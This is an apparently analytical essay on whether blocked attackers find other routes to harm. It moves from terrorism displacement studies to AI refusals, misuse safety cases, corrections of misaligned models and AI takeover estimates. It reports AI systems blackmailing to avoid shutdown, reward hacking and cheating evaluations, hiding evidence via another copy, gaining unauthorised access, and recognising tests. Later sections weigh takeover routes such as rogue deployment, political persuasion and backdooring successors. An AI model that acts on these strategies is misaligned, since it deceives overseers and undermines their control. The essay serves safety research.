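The studies also covered different kinds of attackers. Perry and colleagues say that many attacks in the West Bank came from local initiatives rather than orders from a central leadership. An international group that can organise a hijacking presumably has more money, training and contacts, and so more choice of what to do next. Perry and colleagues also summarise criticisms by two criminologists, Clarke and Newman, who accuse Enders and Sandler of treating such different organisations as if they were closely connected across the world. That criticism is strongest against the claim that blocked attacks move to other countries.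 It is weaker against the claim that terrorists switch methods, because a single group can clearly do that on its own.

Finally, the numbers depend on which attacks are recorded. The Israel Security Agency counted 17,706 attacks from the West Bank, while the Global Terrorism Database has 1,236 for Israel over the same years, even though it includes attacks from Gaza. The Global Terrorism Database relies on news reports, which don't cover every petrol bomb. The database that Enders and Sandler used does too, so a group that switched from hijackings to minor attacks might seem to have become much less active.

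### From numbers of attacks to harm

Most of these studies count attacks, but the offset depends on how much harm the attacks do. Between 2002 and 2006, suicide bombings were less than 5% of attacks in Israel but caused more than half of the deaths. The average suicide bombing therefore killed at least 19 times as many people as the average attack of another kind. If attackers had replaced every bombing that the barrier prevented with an average attack of another kind, the diversion rate would have been 100%, but the replacements would have killed only about 5% as many people as the bombings.

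Metal detectors and embassy walls may have pushed terrorists toward deadlier attacks. Hijackers who want concessions have a reason to keep their hostages alive, while assassins set out to kill. Some of the findings that Lum and colleagues pooled show more attacks with deaths or injuries after airports tightened security. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists attacked people instead of facilities, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater. It is therefore possible that the new attacks did more harm than the security measures prevented, an offset above 100%. This is far from certain, because terrorism was also becoming deadlier for other reasons, including what Enders and Sandler saw as the growing role of religious fundamentalism.

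Averages like these are also of little use for understanding the rare attacks that do the most damage. Screening kept hijackings low for decades, but the hijackers of 11 September 2001 got past it. The five airport studies used data that ended by 1996 and included no such attack.

The attackers in these studies chose among guns, bombs, knives and hostage-taking, methods that many groups already knew how to use. None of the studies concerns a weapon that could kill millions. The Israeli figures still support one part of the argument from scale, because they show that an attacker's fallback can be much less deadly than the method that was blocked.

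The same statistical methods can't directly test what someone planning a pandemic would do if blocked. Perry and colleagues had data on 125 suicide bombings and thought that was too few to support firm conclusions about whether the bombers had moved elsewhere. Serious attempts by small groups to start a pandemic are far rarer, so any estimate has to rely on comparisons with more ordinary attacks. A hijacker who takes up kidnapping is probably most like a biologist who replaces one dangerous virus with another, so the metal-detector studies are more relevant to barriers against a single virus than to barriers against biological attack as a whole.

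## Whether a person refused by one AI system finds another way to do harm

If one AI model refuses to help someone carry out an attack, that person can ask another model, work from textbooks and websites, or switch to a different kind of attack. Only the third option is a change of route, since the first two involve the same plan with different help. But the refusal achieves little if any of the three is easy.

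### Asking another model

OpenAI has reported at least one case that looks like someone going elsewhere after a refusal. Its February 2026 threat report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but weeks later the same user asked it to edit a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian propaganda operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators, apparently ones made by other companies.

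A person refused help with propaganda can easily switch to another AI system, because many models can write it. Someone who needed the most capable model available would have fewer alternatives. A company's own reports can't show how common switching is, because the company has no record of what people do after they leave.

A person refused by every company that keeps its best models private could still turn to an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer of such a model cannot recall it or monitor everyone who uses it. How much the person would lose by switching depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best private ones.

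Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. For each day since the start of the year, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap is six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one. An earlier estimate, covering 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

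The true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to do well on the public ones, and AI companies don't always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models?* also concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models of February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down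 from six to ten through most of 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them.

Suppose a company's model gains a dangerous ability in January but always refuses to use it for attacks. If open-weight models lag by four months, a person it refuses can get the same ability from one of them in May. The refusal delays him by four months, which may not matter much if he is planning over several years. One developer's safeguard can therefore protect people on its own only for about as long as the lag. After that, it protects them only if other developers have equally good safeguards, or if someone has used the time to prepare.

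AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers have anything as good. The lag probably helps more against hacking than against a pandemic. Four months may be enough to fix a software flaw and persuade most people to install the update, but it is much too short to fit air filters in millions of buildings.

An average also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had ever seen, and AISI does not predict that open-weight models will catch up with them as quickly. In later tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models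 by a wide margin*.

Not everyone can use the best open-weight models either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the added risk from the largest ones to come mostly from well-resourced groups, because running and adapting them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Developers of open-weight models can also lengthen the lag on purpose. Z.AI, which helped to write the framework, gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first and published the model's parameters only after safety tests. If every leading developer did this, refusals would come closer to being a shared barrier, but a single developer who didn't could undo much of the others' work.

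### Doing without AI

People planned attacks using libraries, websites and each other before AI models could help. *Marginal risk* is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with these alternatives. If a model only repeats what is in a textbook, its marginal risk is close to zero, and making it refuse has almost no benefit.

Estimates of the risk a new open-weight model adds should compare it with what a person refused by other models can still get. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing it with existing tools and with closed models, which makes sense if the closed models will help anyone who asks. But if those models refuse to help with an attack, a misuser can't use their abilities, so an open-weight model that merely equals them could add a great deal of risk.

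Tse and colleagues warn that each release may look acceptable on its own while the total risk keeps growing. If each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it did, an attack will be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed after the tenth release as it was before the first.

For biological weapons, the uncertainty has been mostly about novices. Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second International AI Safety Report.

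*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks of the kind involved in working with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

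Taken at face value, the result means that a novice refused by every AI model could do almost as well using the internet. Refusals would then prevent little harm, but only because the models were adding little. The trial can't settle this, because only nine people finished the core tasks and it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Models have also become much better since mid-2025.

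Models' scores on written tests are more worrying. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and at working out why an experiment has failed. But the trial suggests that a novice may have trouble turning such advice into results. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with bacteria also suggest that knowledge may not be enough, since the cult had plenty of scientific training but lacked practical skill.

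### Whether AI makes it easier to change methods

The argument that only some blocked attackers would switch to another method depends largely on how long it takes to learn another field. If an AI model could supply the missing skills, more of them would switch, and they would be better at the new method.

AI would help a person move into some fields more than others. A model can do most of the work of hacking itself, but somebody still has to carry out a laboratory procedure after a model explains it. AISI found that in 2023 models could do computer security tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. So AI probably makes it much easier to move from biology to hacking, and does less to help someone move from hacking to biology.

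That weakens the argument from scale, because a virologist with a capable hacking model might have a better fallback than a bomb, at least against poorly defended targets.

The effect would also differ between attackers. States already employ hackers and weapons scientists, so AI mostly saves them time. Bengio and colleagues say that state-linked groups are among those already using AI in cyber operations. Novices would gain a lot in hacking, but the trial suggests they would gain much less in a laboratory. AI may make the most difference to a trained scientist working alone. He already knows how to run an experiment and notice when it has gone wrong, so in a neighbouring field he mostly lacks knowledge. The trial recruited novices, so it didn't measure how much AI would help him.

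But all of these people need a model that will help. A company that trains its model to refuse requests about dangerous viruses will probably train it to refuse requests for cyberattacks too. Someone whom the closed models refuse will get help switching methods mostly from open-weight models, which are several months behind the closed ones.

### A safety case for one pathway

AI companies need a way to decide whether their safeguards are good enough. One proposal is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could help with an attack if it had no safeguards.

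The company wants to show that the assistant doesn't raise the risk from some class of harm, such as biological attacks, above a threshold. To support this, it first claims that the assistant could push the risk that high only by helping novices along one particular pathway. It bases this claim on expert judgement about tests of what the assistant can do. All its later measurements concern that pathway.

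Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if he works on it for more than two weeks. They then calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm if one succeeds. The chance that an attempt succeeds after a person has spent time t on it is p(t), and f(t) describes how long different people will keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The company calculates R for a world without its assistant and for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below the threshold.

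In this model, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. Paid testers try to get answers the assistant should refuse, and the company records how long they take. Suppose a novice would make 240 requests over 120 days to an assistant without safeguards, and safeguards would add 150 days. He would then need 270 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then.

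A simplified example shows how the calculation accounts for people who give up. Suppose 100 people a year begin an attempt. Anyone who keeps going long enough has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes 100 units of harm.

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months needed | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| People who keep going that long | 15 | 50 | 20 |
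| Expected successes | 1.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Expected harm from this pathway | 150 | 500 | 200 |
| People who give up | 85 | 50 | 80 |

Safeguards reduce the uplift from 350 units to 50, so they appear to prevent 300 units of harm. The 80 people who give up add nothing to the total because the model doesn't include anything they do outside this pathway.

Now suppose that everyone who gives up carries out a cruder attack instead, which does one unit of harm on average. The totals become 235 without the assistant, 550 with the assistant but no safeguards, and 280 with both. The safeguards now prevent 270 units rather than 300, an offset of 10%. But the uplift falls from 50 to 45, because even more people would have given up and turned to the cruder attack if the assistant had never existed. So diversion can make the safeguards less valuable without making the company's main claim false.

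The claim that only one pathway matters is harder still to defend if the assistant also helps with the cruder attack. If its help raises the average harm of those attacks from 1 unit to 1.5, the total with safeguards is 320 and the true uplift is 85. A company with a threshold of 60 that looked only at the one pathway would find an uplift of 50 and release the assistant. The claim is supposed to rule this out, so the experts who judge it should ask what the assistant could do for people who have been driven off that pathway as well as for people who have just started.

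If the cruder attack belongs to a different class, the safety case may still be correct as written. The company could write a second safety case for cyberattacks, say, but it would need a separate estimate of the number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume that number is fixed per year. An estimate based on past attempts would leave out people who had just turned to hacking because of the safeguards against biological attack.

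The fixed number also leaves out people whom the assistant tempts into planning an attack. Some of them might never have planned one otherwise, but after months of work they might try a cruder attack when the safeguards stop them. The assistant would then have caused extra harm.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a company could compensate by choosing cautious values. They also acknowledge that a class of attacks with many pathways is hard to test. They suggest, among other things, testing requests for something especially easy or especially close to harmless work. If testers can't get the assistant to help with that, they probably can't get its help with harder tasks either. This is a sensible way to cover switching between similar attacks, such as two kinds of malicious software, but testers would learn little from it about a switch from viruses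 to explosives.

Switching to another company's model affects the calculation differently, because the world without the assistant still contains every other model. Suppose a new open-weight model cuts the time needed without the assistant from 12 months to 8, so that 25 people keep going long enough. The expected harm without the assistant rises from 150 to 250. The work still takes 9 months using the assistant with its safeguards, so the assistant's uplift is zero because nobody gains by using it. The company's safety case is now stronger, even though the world is more dangerous. This is another case of the problem of many small additions, which no company can solve by examining only its own model.

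The safety case may also underestimate some safeguards. The imaginary company bans suspicious users and reports the worst to the police, but the model includes only the time a user loses to a ban. If fear of arrest deters misusers as it did the offenders Rossmo and Summers interviewed, the threat of a police report would prevent some attacks of every kind, including those the safety case doesn't cover.

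### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025) asked specialists in biology and biosecurity for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models became as good as a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to about 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

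By these estimates, AI adds 1.2 percentage points of risk and safeguards remove 1.1 of them. The reduction can't be attributed to refusals alone, because the safeguards also included mandatory screening of DNA orders, which works the same way whichever model a person has used. Combining the two makes the safeguards harder to avoid than one company's refusals.

The question covers any human-caused epidemic, so it includes those caused by people who switch to another model, a textbook or a different virus. Specialists who expected much switching of that kind should have given a figure well above 0.4%. But the question doesn't cover switches to other weapons. A refused person who blew up a train or shut down a power grid instead would lower the chance of an epidemic as much as one who gave up. The fall from 1.5% to 0.4% is therefore an estimate of how much safeguards reduce the risk of human-caused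 epidemics, before subtracting any harm people do by other means.

By a rough calculation, removing 1.1 percentage points of annual risk prevents at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. If each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic, the safeguards would be stopping about one attempt a year. Replacing that attempt with a bombing that killed 20 people would offset about 2% of that benefit. If the chance was only 1 in 10,000, the safeguards would be stopping 110 attempts a year, and replacing each with such a bombing would kill 2,200 people, an offset of 200%.

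More than a hundred serious attempts a year would far exceed anything on record, so the lower figure seems much closer to the truth as long as people fall back on bombs. If AI gave the same people the means to attack hospitals or power grids across a country, each replacement attack might kill many more than 20 people, and the offset would rise in proportion.

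## Whether today's AI systems find a new way to misbehave after a correction

In Yudkowsky's story about the AI that wanted to make people happy, every correction led to a similar plan that the correction didn't cover. AI companies correct their models all the time, mostly by training them on examples of better behaviour, so researchers can check whether anything like this already happens. If it does, training a model out of one kind of misbehaviour should leave a closely related kind in place or bring out a new one, whereas if corrections generalise, related kinds should become rarer together.

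Suppose a model blackmails people in 40% of tests and sabotages its work in 20%, and training then eliminates the blackmail. If sabotage stays at 20%, the correction was narrow, but nothing has replaced the blackmail, so the offset is zero. If sabotage rises to 35%, only the 15-point rise is substitution, and it offsets about 38% of the 40-point drop in blackmail, assuming the two are equally harmful.

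### Corrections that didn't reach far enough

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking* that gives an example of a narrow correction. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by making a program pass its tests without fixing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which learned to reward hack also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others *emergent misalignment*.

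Anthropic's researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. They tested the models on similar prompts and on agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own with tools. Some of these tasks were realistic sessions with the company's coding tool. The misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

Anthropic had run into the same gap with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) attribute this mostly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of agentic misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off, according to the company's shorter account, *Teaching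 Claude why*. The correction had never covered agentic tasks, so the models probably weren't finding a way around it.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI passing up a chance to do something unethical in scenarios like the failed tests. Its misbehaviour rate on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never used blackmail, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

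Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can look corrected until a user mentions a subject from its harmful training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

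In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o first to write insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard tests. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code, the rate was ten times as high, but still only 0.41%. A model trained on a mix of insecure code (90%) and harmless chat had given misaligned answers to 25% of such prompts. The later chat training therefore seems to have removed most of the hidden misbehaviour too.

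In both experiments, the models had learned to behave badly in certain contexts, and the corrections worked less well there than elsewhere. None of the models worked out a new plan, but a developer who doesn't know which contexts to test could still miss the problem.

A year after the blackmail tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. This looks more like Yudkowsky's story, but the models may have had these failures before the correction. To show that a new failure replaced the blackmail, researchers would have to measure how often each occurred before and after the correction.

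### Corrections that carried over

The Anthropic study also reported a correction that worked much more widely, called *inoculation prompting*. Developers tell the model in its training instructions that reward hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model may still learn to hack, but it is less likely to become misaligned in other ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

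Inoculation did worse in some of their own, smaller experiments. They trained models on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in a particular format. Inoculated models rarely did so unless the instruction from their training reappeared, and then they nearly always did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes led them to give Hitler's name. In another experiment, with GPT-4.1, inoculation left less misalignment when the model trained on its own answers than on another model's (11.6% against 21.6% when the training instruction reappeared). This may partly explain Anthropic's better results, since its models probably learned from their own attempts.

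Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training that looked very different from their tests. They used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This training matched the best result from test-like examples while using about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered. The misbehaviour rate was about 1% when Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, and 19% when the researchers left out that step.

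Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI had reported a similar effect in September 2025. After they trained models to reason from a general principle against covert actions, the models acted covertly less often across many tests they hadn't trained on. But as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) points out, the models also took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from the models recognising tests.

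Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, the measured rate of covert action is 8%. If training raises the share of tests it recognises to 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, although the model behaves no better in real use. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. One study covered in the same paper found that openly stated awareness of a test had little effect on how open-weight models behaved.

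Independent researchers have since tried training on written principles with another model. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, had Qwen 3.6-27B write its own ethical dilemmas, answer them with a set of principles in front of it, and learn from its best answers. All the training was single-turn chat. These are its results on behaviour it had not trained on:

| Behaviour | Before | After | Reduction |
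|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, leaks or lethal acts by an email agent | 79.1% | 3.8% | 95% |
| Seeking power, evading shutdown and similar aims | 56.6% | 19.7% | 65% |
| Carrying out harmful requests with tools (score out of 100) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 35% |

All three figures fell, but by very different amounts. Zhang and colleagues also tried two versions of the general technique that Apollo and OpenAI had used. One lowered the first figure to 11.6% and the other to 25.1%. But one variant of their own method, which rewarded the model only for following the principles, raised the harmful-request score to 26.7.

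The broadest test is OpenAI's, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given only the usual training on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one of these, which measures whether a model avoids cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, so it still cheated often.

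Three of the 53 evaluations got significantly worse, fewer than one would expect if substitution were common. Correcting one kind of misbehaviour may also reduce others because some kinds share a cause. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. The benefits of the paper's method for reducing reward hacking carried over between tasks in much the same pattern.

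### Ten failures and the agents that corrected them

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies corrections for ten failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and testing them on a small open-weight model.

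The agents' score depended on how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect result they closed:

fraction closed = (new result − original result) ÷ (1 − original result)

They had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests of the same failure, so a method that fixed one form of the failure and left another would score badly. With two tests, for example, closing 81% of the gap on one and 1% on the other gives a score of 9%.

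For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly every failure in longer, open-ended audits. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalise. These results give some support to Armstrong's hope that an AI could learn what a varied set of prohibitions has in common.

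But Chen and colleagues chose unseen tests that involved the same mechanism as the training tests. A model that lies under pressure may have a different fault from one that lies because a user told it to, and they warn that a fix for one may not help with the other. So their main result shows that a correction can work on new examples of the same failure, but not that it prevents related failures. In a separate experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8 for all ten failures at once, and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, and good scores would not rule these out.

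Monitoring also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The rules forbade using data from the tests, and in only ten attempts (0.6%) an agent instead made training data that imitated a test's format, which is very close to a nearest unblocked strategy. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

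### How cheating affects the measurements

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found far more serious cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, although it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, if those attempts are left out. METR (2026) considers none of these figures reliable.

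METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already told METR about attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A lower measured rate of misbehaviour after a correction could therefore mean that the correction generalised, or that hidden misbehaviour replaced open misbehaviour. METR says outsiders can't tell which without deep access to a company's internal systems.

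### What carries over to a more capable AI

AI agents also got past restrictions several times in 2026. In four of these incidents, according to Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An agent that keeps working at a task after meeting an obstacle has one of the abilities the routing-around argument requires. But it may have no reason to get around obstacles once the task is over. An AI planning a takeover would need a goal that lasted across tasks, and would have to hide that goal from the people training it.

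Experiments on training also provide only indirect evidence about barriers such as vaccines. If corrections generalise well, fewer AIs will want to take over, but the barriers won't work any better against those that still do. The failure of chat training to carry over to agentic tasks doesn't show that a misaligned AI could find a good substitute for a pandemic.

Corrections may fall behind as AI systems take on new tasks. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, in settings that included flying a simulated drone and handling customer records. The safe teacher was about as easy to copy as the other on the training tasks but considerably harder to copy on new ones, because the right precautions depend on the task in a more complicated way than its basic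 steps do.

Nobody seems to have tested the part of Yudkowsky's story in which an AI becomes much more capable *after* a correction. Chen and colleagues applied their methods again to each larger model. Other researchers have checked whether corrections survive further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the safety gains did, but the further training was meant to make the agents more helpful rather than much more intelligent.

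A better experiment would start with two copies of a model and correct one failure in only one of them. Researchers would then give both copies the same training to make them much more capable, and compare them in situations that neither could distinguish from real use. The routing-around argument would gain support if related failures became more common in the corrected copy than in the other, or if the corrected failure returned in a form that required the new abilities. It would lose support if related failures, including ones with a different mechanism, stayed rarer in the corrected copy as both became more capable. Even then, the result would hold only up to the level of ability tested, since the AI in Yudkowsky's story also behaves well after its sixth correction.

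## How much closing the biological route would lower the risk of AI takeover

In about early 2026, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated how much existential risk (the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) would fall if humanity were completely safe from biological catastrophe, including any that an AI might cause. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong, he put the reduction at about 8 percentage points, though he called his numbers rough and expected further debate to change them substantially.

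Larsen considers the argument that closing one route hardly matters, because an AI that wants to take over will improve itself until it finds the next easiest one. He thinks this is persuasive but incomplete, because the AI may not be able to improve itself safely.

### Why a misaligned AI might have to hurry

AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. A misaligned AI therefore has a problem much like its developers', because its successor may not share its goals. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking over if it tries now, while its successor will have a 90% chance. If there is only a 10% chance that the successor will share its goals, waiting gives the first AI a 9% chance of achieving them. It does better to try now, even though it will probably fail.

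Larsen guesses that when AI systems become more useful than humans for making AI progress, a misaligned AI would have a 20% chance of having successors that share its goals. He gives another 20% chance that the successors have different goals but the AIs agree to pursue a compromise, which he calls a values handshake. In the remaining 60% of cases, the AI can neither pass on its goals nor reach a compromise. He expects this share to shrink as AIs get smarter. An AI in this position could also fail to realise it, and would then see no reason to hurry.

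Biodefence would help most against an AI that knows a pandemic is its best chance of taking over early. With that route closed, the AI would have to become more capable before it could win. People would have longer to notice that it was misaligned, to slow AI development or to get better at alignment.

### The estimate

Larsen draws the line between early and later AIs at *TED-AI* (top-expert-dominating AI), which outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. He thinks preventing every takeover before TED-AI would remove about a quarter of existential risk. In the scenarios that make up the other three quarters, he expects the AI to wait, because it can protect its goals from training and can align its successors, control them or give them hidden backdoors.

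He then asks how an early AI would try to take over. It might release a biological weapon and outcompete the survivors with robots or human cultists. It might use persuasion to capture AI companies and governments, start an uprising of drones and humanoid robots, build nanotechnology, or do something nobody has thought of. The biological route seems the most compelling to him, and he gives it a third of the probability. He puts the chance of AI takeover at around 70%, so the calculation is

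1/4 × 1/3 × 70% ≈ 5.8%

He rounds this to 6% and raises it to about 8% because later AIs might also use biological weapons. He chooses the extra two points by judgement, without a separate calculation.

Larsen's estimate assumes complete safety from biological attack, which would be hard to achieve because an AI could respond to a vaccine against one virus by designing another. Some biosecurity specialists therefore prefer masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps to defences against particular germs. Every germ has to enter the body to infect someone, so these defences are close to being shared barriers within biology, at least for germs that people breathe in. But they would have to reach nearly everyone, and Larsen points out that an AI might eventually send drones or nanotechnology into the shelters. Real defences would probably lower the risk by less than he estimates for perfect ones.

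### Whether a later AI would take over anyway

Larsen uses the figure of a quarter both for the share of existential risk that would disappear if early takeovers became impossible and for the chance that a misaligned AI acts early instead of waiting. These quantities are equal only if preventing an early takeover is never followed by a later one.

That seems too optimistic. The first AI has a reason to hurry because its successor may want something different, but the successor may still be misaligned with humans. If biodefence stops the first AI and the second takes over a year later, humanity still loses. The benefit therefore depends on what people do with the extra time.

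In another post, Larsen put the chance that slowing down for a few months would be enough to avoid a takeover at about 30%. A fellow forecaster replied that it was more like 65%, counting cases in which nobody needed to slow down. If closing the biological route gained a similar few months, about 1.8 of the 5.8 points would remain using Larsen's estimate, and about 3.8 using the other forecaster's.

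Both figures are for a deliberate slowdown, when people presumably know they have a problem. Biodefence might delay an AI without anyone noticing that it had planned an attack, and then nobody would have a special reason to use the time well. The two forecasters also disagreed about how much time there would be. Larsen expects AIs to go from broadly superhuman to wildly superhuman within a few months, while the other forecaster's central estimate for getting from TED-AI to superintelligence was a year or slightly more.

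### Whether politics is easier than a pandemic

One commenter thought political persuasion looked easier than a biological attack. The attack would require a rogue deployment, meaning copies of the AI running outside its developers' control, and then time to build the weapon. The AI would also need human followers who could survive the pandemic and rebuild civilisation under its direction. Governments might work out what had happened and use nuclear weapons on the followers, or bomb one another in the chaos.

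To take the political route, the AI would mostly have to persuade its company or government to trust it more than later models. The commenter thought Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had already managed a "baby version" of this without really trying, presumably because some of their users became attached to them and didn't want them replaced.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a similar case for an AI that works through people. The AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them take over a country, as Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte did without AI. The essay considers the objection that other people limited what such leaders could do, and replies that the leaders still had a great deal of power. That is true, but they were also among the few who succeeded out of the many who wanted to rule a country. Their careers show that the route exists, but are much weaker evidence of how often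 an attempt would work.

An early AI might have an easier task than they did, because it could begin with a company that already relied on it. But its developers could read what it said to people, and newer models would compete for the same trust. The comment seems right that the biological route has more steps that could go wrong, but it is less clear that an AI could rely on the political route.

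If politics is the easier route, Larsen's estimate falls for two reasons. Fewer early AIs would choose biology, and those that did would give up less by switching. The biological route might still matter to an AI that tried persuasion first and failed, but closing a fallback would lower the risk less than closing the AI's first choice.

The commenter also asked why an AI capable of a rogue deployment would use it to build a weapon when it could instead sabotage the training of its successors and insert a backdoor to control them. It would then have no reason to hurry. Larsen had already counted AIs with backdoors among the three quarters that wait, so the remaining question is whether that share should be higher.

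### What an early AI would do next

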